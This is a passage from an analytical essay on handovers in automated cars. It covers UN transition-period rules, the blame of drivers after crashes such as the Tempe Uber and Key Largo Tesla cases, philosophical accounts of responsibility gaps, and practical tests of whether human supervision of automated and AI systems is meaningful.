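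The scheme's defenders can fairly say that nobody has to take over four seconds into the period. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends, so users can spend most of it looking around before they take the wheel. A fixed grace period after takeover would also excuse some very bad driving. This is persuasive as long as users know that they can wait, but the experiments suggest that many people will take the wheel before looking around.

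### What the UN rules require

The ten-second figure comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. According to the Department for Transport, the system must give the person clear visual and audible warnings and at least ten seconds to respond. If the person does not respond, the system must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the Law Commissions describe as a slow stop in lane with the hazard lights on. The Commissions also report that many respondents doubted whether ten seconds was enough.

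Newer UN rules cover a much wider range of automated driving systems. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185, on approving vehicles, and a global technical regulation, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Straits Times gives January 2027, while Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an expected date about a month after adoption.

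The draft of the new approval regulation set no minimum transition period, according to the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence. Manufacturers would instead have to use their safety case (the structured argument and evidence that a vehicle is safe) to justify the time they allow. The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs lists later amendments to the fallback requirements, so the adopted text may differ from the department's description.

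Draft guidance from the same process does not specify where a car should stop. Examples listed by GlobalAutoRegs include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, and leaving the highway to park in the nearest space. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) includes a firmer standard suggested by SAE International, under which a car that leaves the conditions it was built for should aim to stop somewhere safe that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over. If British ministers wrote something similar into their requirements, a user whose car stopped illegally in a motorway lane would have a better chance of relying on section 48(2), although the word "aim" would still leave much room for dispute.

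The Department for Transport has sought views on a British minimum period. A minimum would stop manufacturers from competing to offer the shortest period, and would give people who switch between cars a period they could rely on. But it risks becoming the standard period everywhere. The department already calls ten seconds a "de facto international benchmark", even though the rule was written for lane keeping on motorways.

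Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) argue in *Regulating the future* that regulators should start with robust safety standards and re-examine them as data come in from real vehicles. Tightening the rules only after accidents would cost more and damage public confidence. That favours starting with a generous minimum transition period, because too short a period would put users and other motorists at risk while regulators gathered evidence.

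### Should users have to notice problems themselves?

British users-in-charge do not have to respond to anything on the road unless they receive a transition demand. The table compares this with the rules and proposals that the Law Commissions reviewed in January 2022. The foreign rules may have changed since then.

| Rules | What the user must respond to without a request |
|---|---|
| Great Britain | Nothing that is part of driving |
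| Germany | "Obvious circumstances" showing that the conditions for using the system no longer apply |
| France | Orders from police and traffic officers, and approaching emergency vehicles |
| Australia (2021 proposal) | Mechanical failures and emergency vehicles |
| SAE Level 3 | Evident vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre |

German law allows drivers to turn their attention away from the road, but they must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or "ready to perceive". When the upper house of the German parliament considered the rule, important road signs and bad weather came up as examples of obvious circumstances. A driver reading a book may well notice that it has started to snow heavily, but she is unlikely to see a road sign or realise that the car has ignored it.

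France's list is more specific. The user must be able to take back control "immediately" to obey an order to stop, follow a traffic officer's directions or let an emergency vehicle pass. Australia's National Transport Commission proposed a softer deadline, requiring users to regain control "without undue delay". The Law Commissions objected that it may be hard to say what delay is undue, which is a serious problem when criminal liability depends on it. SAE's standard also expects a good deal of the Level 3 user, who should switch on the hazard lights and steer onto the shoulder after a tyre bursts.

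Countries differ on who must respond when a police officer signals a self-driving car to stop. In France, the user must respond. In Britain, the car must respond to an appropriate signal, and according to the Department for Transport's notes, it commits a traffic infraction if it fails to stop. The regulator would then take this up with the authorised self-driving entity. Under draft UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the automated system needs a way to detect and respond to an officer's instructions, but it can respond by handing control to the person in the seat. That seems sensible, because the person has to act only after the system has prompted her.

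China's mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will strengthen requirements for user training and information to prevent misuse, Xinhua reports in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that drafting had finished by late June and the standard was awaiting approval. Training could help users recognise a takeover request and understand the car's limits, but it would not help them see a hazard while they are looking at a screen.

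The British rule can also misplace responsibility by protecting a user who notices a danger and does nothing. Suppose the woman glances up, sees that her car is heading for a broken-down van, has time to brake, and goes back to her book. Most people would blame her for the crash, but section 47(2) protects her from any offence arising from the way the car was driven. An exception for users who notice a danger would remove that protection, but prosecutors would have to prove what she saw, and cautious users would have a reason never to look up.

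## Who is blamed when a handover fails, and is the blame deserved?

When a handover fails, people tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls, even if they accept that this person had little chance of preventing the harm. Some of that blame is deserved. In two well-documented US cases, the driver was looking at a phone or reaching for one. But the companies had made decisions that made an inattentive driver more dangerous, and in one of the cases only the driver was prosecuted.

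### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs blame, which protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This differs from a responsibility gap, where nobody is properly answerable, because somebody does answer for the failure, but it is the wrong person or they take more than their share of the blame.

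One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and water drained from the core. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

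Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers also had instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Even the presidential commission, which recognised these wider problems, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

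Her other case is Air France 447, where American news reports led with the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only later in its story that Airbus was already replacing the speed probes.

Elish traces the pattern to rules as well as news coverage. Software controls an airliner for most of a flight, but US regulations still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation. She writes, "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly." Certification adds to the problem because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned. A fixed transition period in a car could have the same effect. If the demand was valid and the ten seconds ran out, the records will attribute the failure to the user because the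 car worked as specified.

These case studies show that moral crumple zones can occur, but not how often. Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, and she limits her claim to cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States. It is also hard to show that blame is misplaced without first establishing how much the operators deserved, which can't be determined from headlines.

Elish does discuss a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had typed the commands, but the press and the courts focused on the software and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients' complaints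 of pain. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed unfairly in the first days after a dramatic accident, when their role is visible but the software's faults have not yet been found.

*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors for cars with low-level automation and 9.8% for other vehicles. Reporters may have been quick to blame the person in an automated car, or those drivers may really have been more distracted, as research on attention would predict. Speeding was also more common, at 24.0% against 13.1%, which is harder to explain as a lapse in monitoring, so the two groups of drivers may simply have differed.

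### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Experiments can separate these explanations better because the researchers decide what the driver and the car did. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a preprint of a paper published in 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. A person or a machine could fill either role.

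In one type of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who had made the mistake, and whether that driver was a person or a machine made no significant difference. In the other type, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both had made mistakes. Here participants blamed the machine less than the person, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

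The difference seems to arise because people blame the machine less when a human can share the blame. The table gives the machine's average rating when nobody prevented the crash. The ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, and they cover both the car and the company that made it.

| Who was driving | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | Not tested | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a second machine as backup | 68.0 | Not tested |
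| Machine, with a person as backup | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Person, with a machine as backup | 53.5 | 48.5 |

In the first study, the machine behaves identically in the second and third rows, but its rating is about 11 points lower when the backup is a person. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the result. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will underreact to faults in partly automated cars, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed instead of relying on lawsuits.

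The effect did not appear in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The vignettes also contain little about handovers themselves. Participants read that the backup driver failed to act, but not whether a person in that position could have acted in time.

### Blame for crashes the driver could hardly avoid

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had 250 participants each read one of five stories about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. In one story he had been watching the road carefully. In the other four he was looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

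Participants rated the distracted drivers' situation awareness about 31 points lower than the attentive driver's on a 100-point scale, and they thought that drivers with less awareness were less able to avoid the crash. But this perceived reduction in ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They held distracted drivers about ten points more responsible than the attentive one. The estimated responsibility ratings for the car and its manufacturer were roughly 65 and 56 points below the driver's, and participants did not shift blame towards either when the driver was less able to respond.

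Someone who chooses to read the news in a car he is supposed to supervise has reduced his own ability to respond, so blaming him is as reasonable as blaming a drunk driver for slow reactions. It is harder to justify blaming the man whose mind wandered, because nobody decides to daydream, and decades of research suggest that people supervising a reliable machine will do it. The participants still held him about as responsible as the man who chose to read. Blame is hardest to justify for the driver who was paying full attention and still failed. The participants blamed him somewhat less than the other two, but still far more than the carmaker.

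Both experiments therefore found that people put most of the blame on the driver, and Beckers and colleagues cite several other studies of partly automated cars with the same result. For fully autonomous cars, people mostly blame the manufacturer. Having a steering wheel seems to greatly increase how much a person is blamed, whether or not they have time to use it.

This could matter in British courts. If a user-in-charge took over after her car made a mistake, a court would have to expect less of someone who had just looked up from a book in order to judge her fairly. Participants in the experiment did not make this allowance.

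### What drivers say about sudden handovers

*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) describes the problem from the users' point of view, based on interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with 16 American owners of partly automated cars. Thirteen were men and twelve drove Teslas, so they do not represent drivers in general, and they were recalling events that may have happened months earlier.

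One driver said her car had never handed back control without a good reason. Others found handovers frightening. A woman in California said the car "dumps me out of autopilot whenever things get slightly confusing", including at roadworks where the lane markings had disappeared. A man in Washington state described rural roads where the system would disengage at a right-angled bend that it couldn't see around. He thought a driver who wasn't paying attention could go off a cliff.

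Some handovers were accidental. The same man had to keep steady pressure on the steering wheel to show that he was there, but if he flinched and gripped it harder, he took control without meaning to. Another driver said that barely touching the brake pedal would switch the system off. A record of such an event would show an input that looked deliberate, even though the driver had not decided to take over.

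Drivers may also struggle to defend themselves afterwards. Only the Californian gave the researchers her car's data logs, and she could not have got them without her state's privacy law. She had also read that Tesla blamed another owner's crash on the use of the shortest following distance, a setting that Tesla itself offers. She said everyone in her area used that setting because other cars would otherwise keep cutting in.

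### The Uber test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Elish recounts that within days the police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible.

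According to the NTSB's final report, published in 2019, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and so failed to predict her path. When it identified the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, while the fastest group average for takeover time in the 129 studies described earlier was 0.69 seconds. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

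The handover was hopeless, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for a warning. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down at her phone, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which made the job more monotonous and removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone.

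Arizona prosecuted only one of them. In 2019, a prosecutor there found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Tempe is therefore an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez was seriously at fault. The case still supports Elish's argument because only Vasquez was convicted, although her employer had designed a system that relied almost entirely on her attention and did little to monitor it.

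### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury gave a more divided answer in 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road throughout. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at around 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the SUV. She was killed and he was badly injured.

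Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he had taken his eyes off the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had failed to keep them attentive and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

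On 1 August 2025, the federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant in the trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

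The percentages fit the experiments, since the driver got twice as much fault as the company. But the verdict doesn't look much like the underreaction that Awad and colleagues feared. The jurors spent weeks hearing about the system's design, whereas participants in an experiment read a few sentences. The verdict is consistent with the Therac-25 case, where blame moved to the manufacturer once people knew how the machine had failed, although a single verdict can't establish a trend.

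### How long the hazard was visible

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has examined many more Autopilot crashes. In 2022, it reported on 16 in which Teslas had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before impact.

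The second finding led to suspicions that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could say the driver was in control. NHTSA's figures do not show that, since a system might also disengage at the last moment because it has detected a situation it can't handle. Whatever the reason, a rule that blamed whoever was in control at the moment of impact would have blamed the driver in nearly all such crashes, after a "handover" too short for anyone to use. US crash reporting rules avoid this by covering any reportable crash in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

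NHTSA closed its larger investigation in April 2024. It had enough information to judge how long the hazard was visible in 109 crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19.

Tesla's defenders can use these numbers to blame the drivers, since most had time to brake and watching the road was their job. NHTSA concluded from the same numbers that the system was not keeping drivers engaged, because so many failed to respond to something in plain view. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with such permissive automation. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

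Both arguments can be right, because a driver's carelessness does not excuse a design that made carelessness likely. But the investigation can't show how likely the design made carelessness, because it covered only crashes and left out cases where drivers looked up and braked in time.

### One crash and five philosophers' answers

Somebody did something wrong in all these cases, but philosophers disagree about cases where perhaps nobody did. In the earlier version of the roadworks crash where the woman with the book swerves into the lorry, everyone involved seems to have a good excuse. Suppose also that the lorry driver is injured, that machine-learning software decided when to issue the demand, and that the company and the regulator knew ten seconds would be too short for a few people and accepted the risk.

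Matthias would say that nobody is responsible, because the woman could not have known what was in the next lane and the engineers could not have predicted what the software would do at these cones. Goetze (2022) restates the argument in *Mind the Gap*. With many machine learning techniques, the computer does much of the programming, so people lose control well before anybody uses the product. Blaming the engineers because they are the nearest people left would be scapegoating. The argument is strong when applied to the timing of the demand but weaker when applied to its length, because people chose the ten seconds.

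Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, denies that unpredictability removes responsibility. If someone uses a dangerous machine that she knows behaves randomly, she is responsible for the harm it does because she knew she couldn't control it. He thinks automated cars are better understood as junior partners in a collaboration. If an adult and a child rob a bank together on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Similarly, the people who start, supervise and manage what the machine does are responsible.

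Who is responsible depends on the arrangement. Nyholm thinks the driver is responsible if she supervises the car and would step in when necessary, which is roughly how Tesla described its customers after a fatal crash in 2016. He holds the makers mainly responsible if they monitor the car and update it to fit their own view of how it should drive. He suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. In the roadworks crash, the answer to most of these questions is the company. The woman chose the destination, but she was not supervising the driving and British law would not expect her to.

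Nyholm's argument is weakest where it relies on a supervising driver who "would take over" if needed. The experiments on attention show that she often would not. Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could arise if people lost control of a machine altogether, and it is not obvious that anybody controls the car for a second or two after the driver grabs the wheel.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there cannot be a responsibility gap, which they define as a case where blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to blame someone, and people can only have a reason to do what is possible, so there must be somebody to blame. They think people who see such gaps have overlooked either an excuse, which makes blame unfitting, or indirect blame. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to steer properly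 but is still to blame for having got into the car. With an automated car, engineers, manufacturers or regulators may be indirectly to blame.

They think what matters is whether there was a "control gap", which exists when a system has less control than it ought to have and therefore exposes people to an unacceptable risk. On this view, the first question about the roadworks crash is whether ten seconds was good enough. If it led too many people to swerve into lorries, there was a control gap, and those who could have closed it are to blame unless they have an excuse. If the risk was acceptable, the crash was an accident, like one caused by a sober driver dazzled by the sun, and nobody deserves blame for it.

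This has the practical advantage of directing attention to the design before anyone gets hurt. However, the argument against gaps rules out only cases in which blame is fitting and nobody can receive it. A "responsibility gap" in the more modest sense that opened this discussion, where harm merely *seems* to call for somebody to answer, is not ruled out.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He is concerned with answering for harm, not with deserving blame for it. On his account, someone must answer for a harm if she helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. His model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to shrug and call it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what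 happened and an assurance that he took care.

After the roadworks crash, the woman, the software engineers, the people who designed the chime and the officials who approved the ten seconds would all have to answer to the injured man, even if their contribution was small. But if the emergency stopping software also had a fault, its programmers would not have to answer for this crash, because the software never activated after she took the wheel and so the fault did not help to cause it.

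Kiener admits that this abundance creates a dilemma, because holding everybody to account is impracticable and picking out a few people is arbitrary. He suggests that someone can volunteer, which gives others permission to hold that person to account. The danger is that in practice the injured man will start with the woman who was at the wheel, because hers is the only name he knows.

Goetze also accepts that nobody may be blameworthy, but he places the duty to respond mainly on the professionals who built the system. If a young child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents are not to blame, but they should apologise, help clean up and check that the cousin is all right. They have this duty, and a stranger at the next table does not, because their past choices helped shape how the child behaves. Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement". Developers are similarly entangled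 with their software because they chose its training data, set its goals and decided when it was ready.

The engineers should therefore explain to the lorry driver why the demand came when it did, help put things right and change the system. A company can do this. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in 2016, Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility," and promised to update the software. It is less clear what an individual engineer should do if her employer's lawyers forbid her to speak to the victim, or if she had wanted a longer transition period and lost the argument.

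### Where they really disagree

This dispute is partly about words. Matthias, Kiener and Goetze could all agree that nobody deserves blame for the roadworks crash, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree too if the risk was acceptable. Matthias finds a gap because he asks who can fairly be held responsible for the machine's action, while Kiener finds an abundance because he asks who owes an explanation.

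Nyholm and Matthias disagree about whether choosing to release a machine that isn't fully predictable is enough to make someone responsible for what it does. Nyholm thinks it often is, while Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the makers responsible, at least where they took proper care. The UK avoids having to decide by making a company answerable to the regulator for how its cars drive, without making it guilty of their traffic offences.

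They also disagree about what responsibility remains when everyone has a good excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a blameless accident leaves no blame unassigned. Kiener and Goetze think people connected with the harm still owe the victim something that a bystander does not. Their position seems closer to how most people would judge a carmaker that paid the lorry driver's hospital bills through an insurer and refused to tell him anything. But it gives little help in deciding whom to punish, and neither of them says it should.

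Small changes to the example would remove most of the dispute. All of these accounts would allow blaming the company if its own tests had shown that one user in ten swerved into the next lane and it launched the car anyway, or blaming the woman if she had muffled the chime. The Tempe and Key Largo crashes were of this kind, with identifiable failures by both the driver and the company. The difficulty was dividing the blame fairly between them, and Arizona's prosecutors and Florida's jurors divided it very differently.

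## When is human supervision meaningful rather than nominal?

Whether a supervisor deserves blame for a failed handover depends partly on whether she could have changed the outcome. Her supervision is nominal if she lacks the time, knowledge, attention or power to do so. Supervision that can make a difference is usually called "meaningful human control". Under the leading philosophical account, the system must respond to human reasons, and somebody must understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. This explains why a hand on the wheel is little proof of control, but it is hard for an outsider to check whether these conditions are met. Recent research on oversight offers more practical tests, and many supervisors would fail at least one of them.

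### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Involving a person is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on may launch a missile without knowing anything about what she is approving.

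In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They started from a theory of ordinary action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for what they do if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger in the street may know that he should help but be unable to leave the house, so the reason does not affect what he does. A brainwashed man acts on reasons that are not his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply similar requirements to the whole process.

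The first condition is tracking. The system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so its behaviour should change if those reasons change. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates the difficulty. It gave the right answers by detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A car might similarly learn to stop at painted crossings rather than for pedestrians, and it would seem to be under control until somebody crossed elsewhere.

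The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will use it responsibly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is a responsibility gap in this case, because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

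Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system directly. A commander could have meaningful control over a weapon that selects its own targets if she understands it and uses it only where it will behave as she intends. Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If she knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, she is culpable because the weapon is under her control.

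Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators should check in advance whether a system will allow them to do their duty, and that designers should make this check possible. A driver can hardly make this check if the manufacturer won't tell her which hazards the car tends to miss.

### Why a hand on the wheel proves little

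*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. It orders reasons by how closely each bears on what the car does. An intention to brake now is "proximal", a plan to get home safely is more "distal", and traffic laws and social norms are more distal still.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The car was fully responsive to the driver's immediate intentions (his "proximal reasons"), and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to reach his destination safely, and the car could not act on that intention because its sensors had missed the lorry. It also could not detect that he wasn't ready to take over. If it could have, it might have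 been able to slow down and stop in the emergency lane. They conclude that a driver does not have meaningful control just because the car responds to the wheel and pedals.

On their account, operating the vehicle isn't necessary either. A train passenger cannot steer or brake, but the train still takes her to work as she planned. Better automation can therefore increase human control if it makes a car more responsive to what people care about. Calvert and colleagues similarly hold that the conditions for meaningful control can be met without anyone operating the vehicle. In principle, a car with no steering wheel could meet them, as long as somebody at the company understood its limits and accepted responsibility for how it drove.

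Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule for settling conflicts, under which a car follows the driver's most immediate intention unless that intention conflicts with a more distal reason, such as a plan or a duty. They illustrate it with two invented drivers. Lucy is driving herself home in thick fog when her car steers around a wreck she hasn't seen, because hitting it would defeat her plan to get home. John, whose car is driving itself, reaches the same wreck and doesn't want to stop. His car pulls over anyway because drivers have a duty to help. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the controls no longer respond.

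John has his hands on the wheel but no control over where the car goes. The car has in effect prevented him from taking over, which would be hard to defend if he had been rushing an injured child to hospital. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regard the choice of which reasons a car should follow as a moral and political question on which reasonable people may disagree, and they are not necessarily recommending cars like John's.

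### When reasons conflict or run out

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, which leaves a large gap in the theory. A regulator might want a car that never breaks the speed limit, while its owner wants one that keeps up with traffic. Each could complain that the other's preferred car was out of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. But the conflict would exist under any theory, and theirs at least requires designers to decide whose reasons the car will follow.

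Reasons may also fail to settle what to do, a problem Kozlovski (2025) discusses in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Suppose there are equally good reasons for a car to wait behind a cyclist and to overtake slowly. The car would track those reasons either way, so the tracking condition can't show that anybody controlled the choice. The same may be true of the length of a transition period, if careful engineers could defend either 10 seconds or 15. Tracing is more useful here, because somebody chose the number and can explain why.

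Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, raises a deeper objection. He argues that a system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an action, and not just whatever motivates its user. But many moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, hold that such reasons are the same for everyone. A pedestrian's safety gives the driver, the engineer and a passer-by the same reason to want the car to stop. If the car stops for that reason, this doesn't show whose control it is under.

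One answer is that many reasons for acting come with a role. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a professor, who has a duty to her own students that a stranger does not share. They apply this idea to cases where one person with a definite role supervises an AI system. The idea is less helpful on the road, where the user, the company and the regulator all have roles and may all have a duty to protect the same pedestrian.

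Even a perfect theory of control might not protect a supervisor from unfair blame. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes asking 520 people about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. When the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but how much they blamed the nurse who operated it did not differ significantly. In a separate experiment with 260 people, participants blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to authorise every decision or only intervene when necessary. These results suggest that moral crumple zones could persist even if designs improve. They don't count against the two conditions, which concern who ought to answer for harm.

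### Six questions an outsider could check

An inspector would struggle to establish whether a system tracks the right reasons, or what its designer understands about her own moral position. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical approach, dividing oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is unavailable, or if the supervisor doesn't notice it or misinterprets it. Intervention fails if the supervisor lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if no workable action would reduce the harm. A company that ignores these conditions may end up with an illusion of control, in which the supervisor is responsible for harm she cannot prevent.

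Their conditions can be turned into six questions:

- How long does the supervisor have between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which she could prevent harm, and how long do people in her position actually need?
- Does she receive the information she would need to recognise a mistake, including some that does not come from the system she is checking?
- Has she shown, in tests that included realistic failures, that she can recognise mistakes and correct them?
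- Can she stay attentive for the whole trip or shift, given how rarely anything goes wrong and how many cases she handles?
- Can she stop the system without asking permission or being penalised for the delay?
- If she does intervene, will it prevent the harm?

Most of the evidence should already exist in event logs, training records, staffing plans and test results. An inspector who finds that a reviewer has 20 seconds for a document that takes five minutes to read can conclude that the supervision is nominal without a theory of moral responsibility.

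Failing to meet one condition can be enough to make supervision nominal. For example, a supervisor who is asleep is useless even if she has every other advantage. But whether a supervisor meets the conditions depends on the kind of failure. A radiologist who sees one scan at a time may have no chance of noticing that a diagnostic system is slowly becoming less accurate. A safety officer who compares results over several weeks might notice easily, though too late for the first patients.

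Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring exercise, they found a risk that two people with formal oversight duties would each leave the work to the other. The exercises did not measure whether using the framework reduces harm, so passing a checklist like this is weaker evidence that supervision is meaningful than failing it is evidence that supervision is nominal.

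The table applies the questions to three kinds of supervisor.

| Question | Level 2 driver | User-in-charge after a transition demand | Person approving an AI agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for many hazards, if she is already watching | Depends on the transition period | Usually enough, unless her workload rushes her |
| Information | Sees the road but not what the car has missed | Has to work out the situation from scratch | Often sees only the next step |
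| Competence | Can drive, but may misjudge the system's limits | Can drive, but may be out of practice | Varies with the task |
| Attention | Has to watch for the whole trip | Has to notice an alert | Likely to fade as requests pile up |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Usually, though her employer may reward speed |
| Effective action | Can brake or steer | Can take over if she has time | Can refuse this step, but perhaps not undo earlier ones |

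A Level 2 driver has working brakes and the authority to use them, but decades of vigilance research suggest that she will not keep watching a reliable machine for hours. Calvert and colleagues report a similar problem among people who supervise the systems that hold ships in position, who described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once. The driver's supervision may therefore be meaningful at the start of a trip and nominal an hour later, unless something keeps her attentive.

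A user-in-charge does not supervise the car before the transition demand, so her presence should not count as a check on how it drives. Until then, someone at the authorised self-driving entity has to meet the tracing condition. After the demand, the most important questions are whether she has enough time and information. Even if she takes the wheel in time, her control is nominal until she knows what is around her.

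The person approving an AI agent's actions usually has time to decide, because the agent waits for her. Suppose it is tidying a company's files and asks for permission to delete a folder called "old reports". She can take all afternoon, and she can refuse. But nothing in the request shows that the payroll software reads from that folder. If she approves it, she causes the deletion and the log will contain her name, although she had no way of knowing what she was agreeing to.

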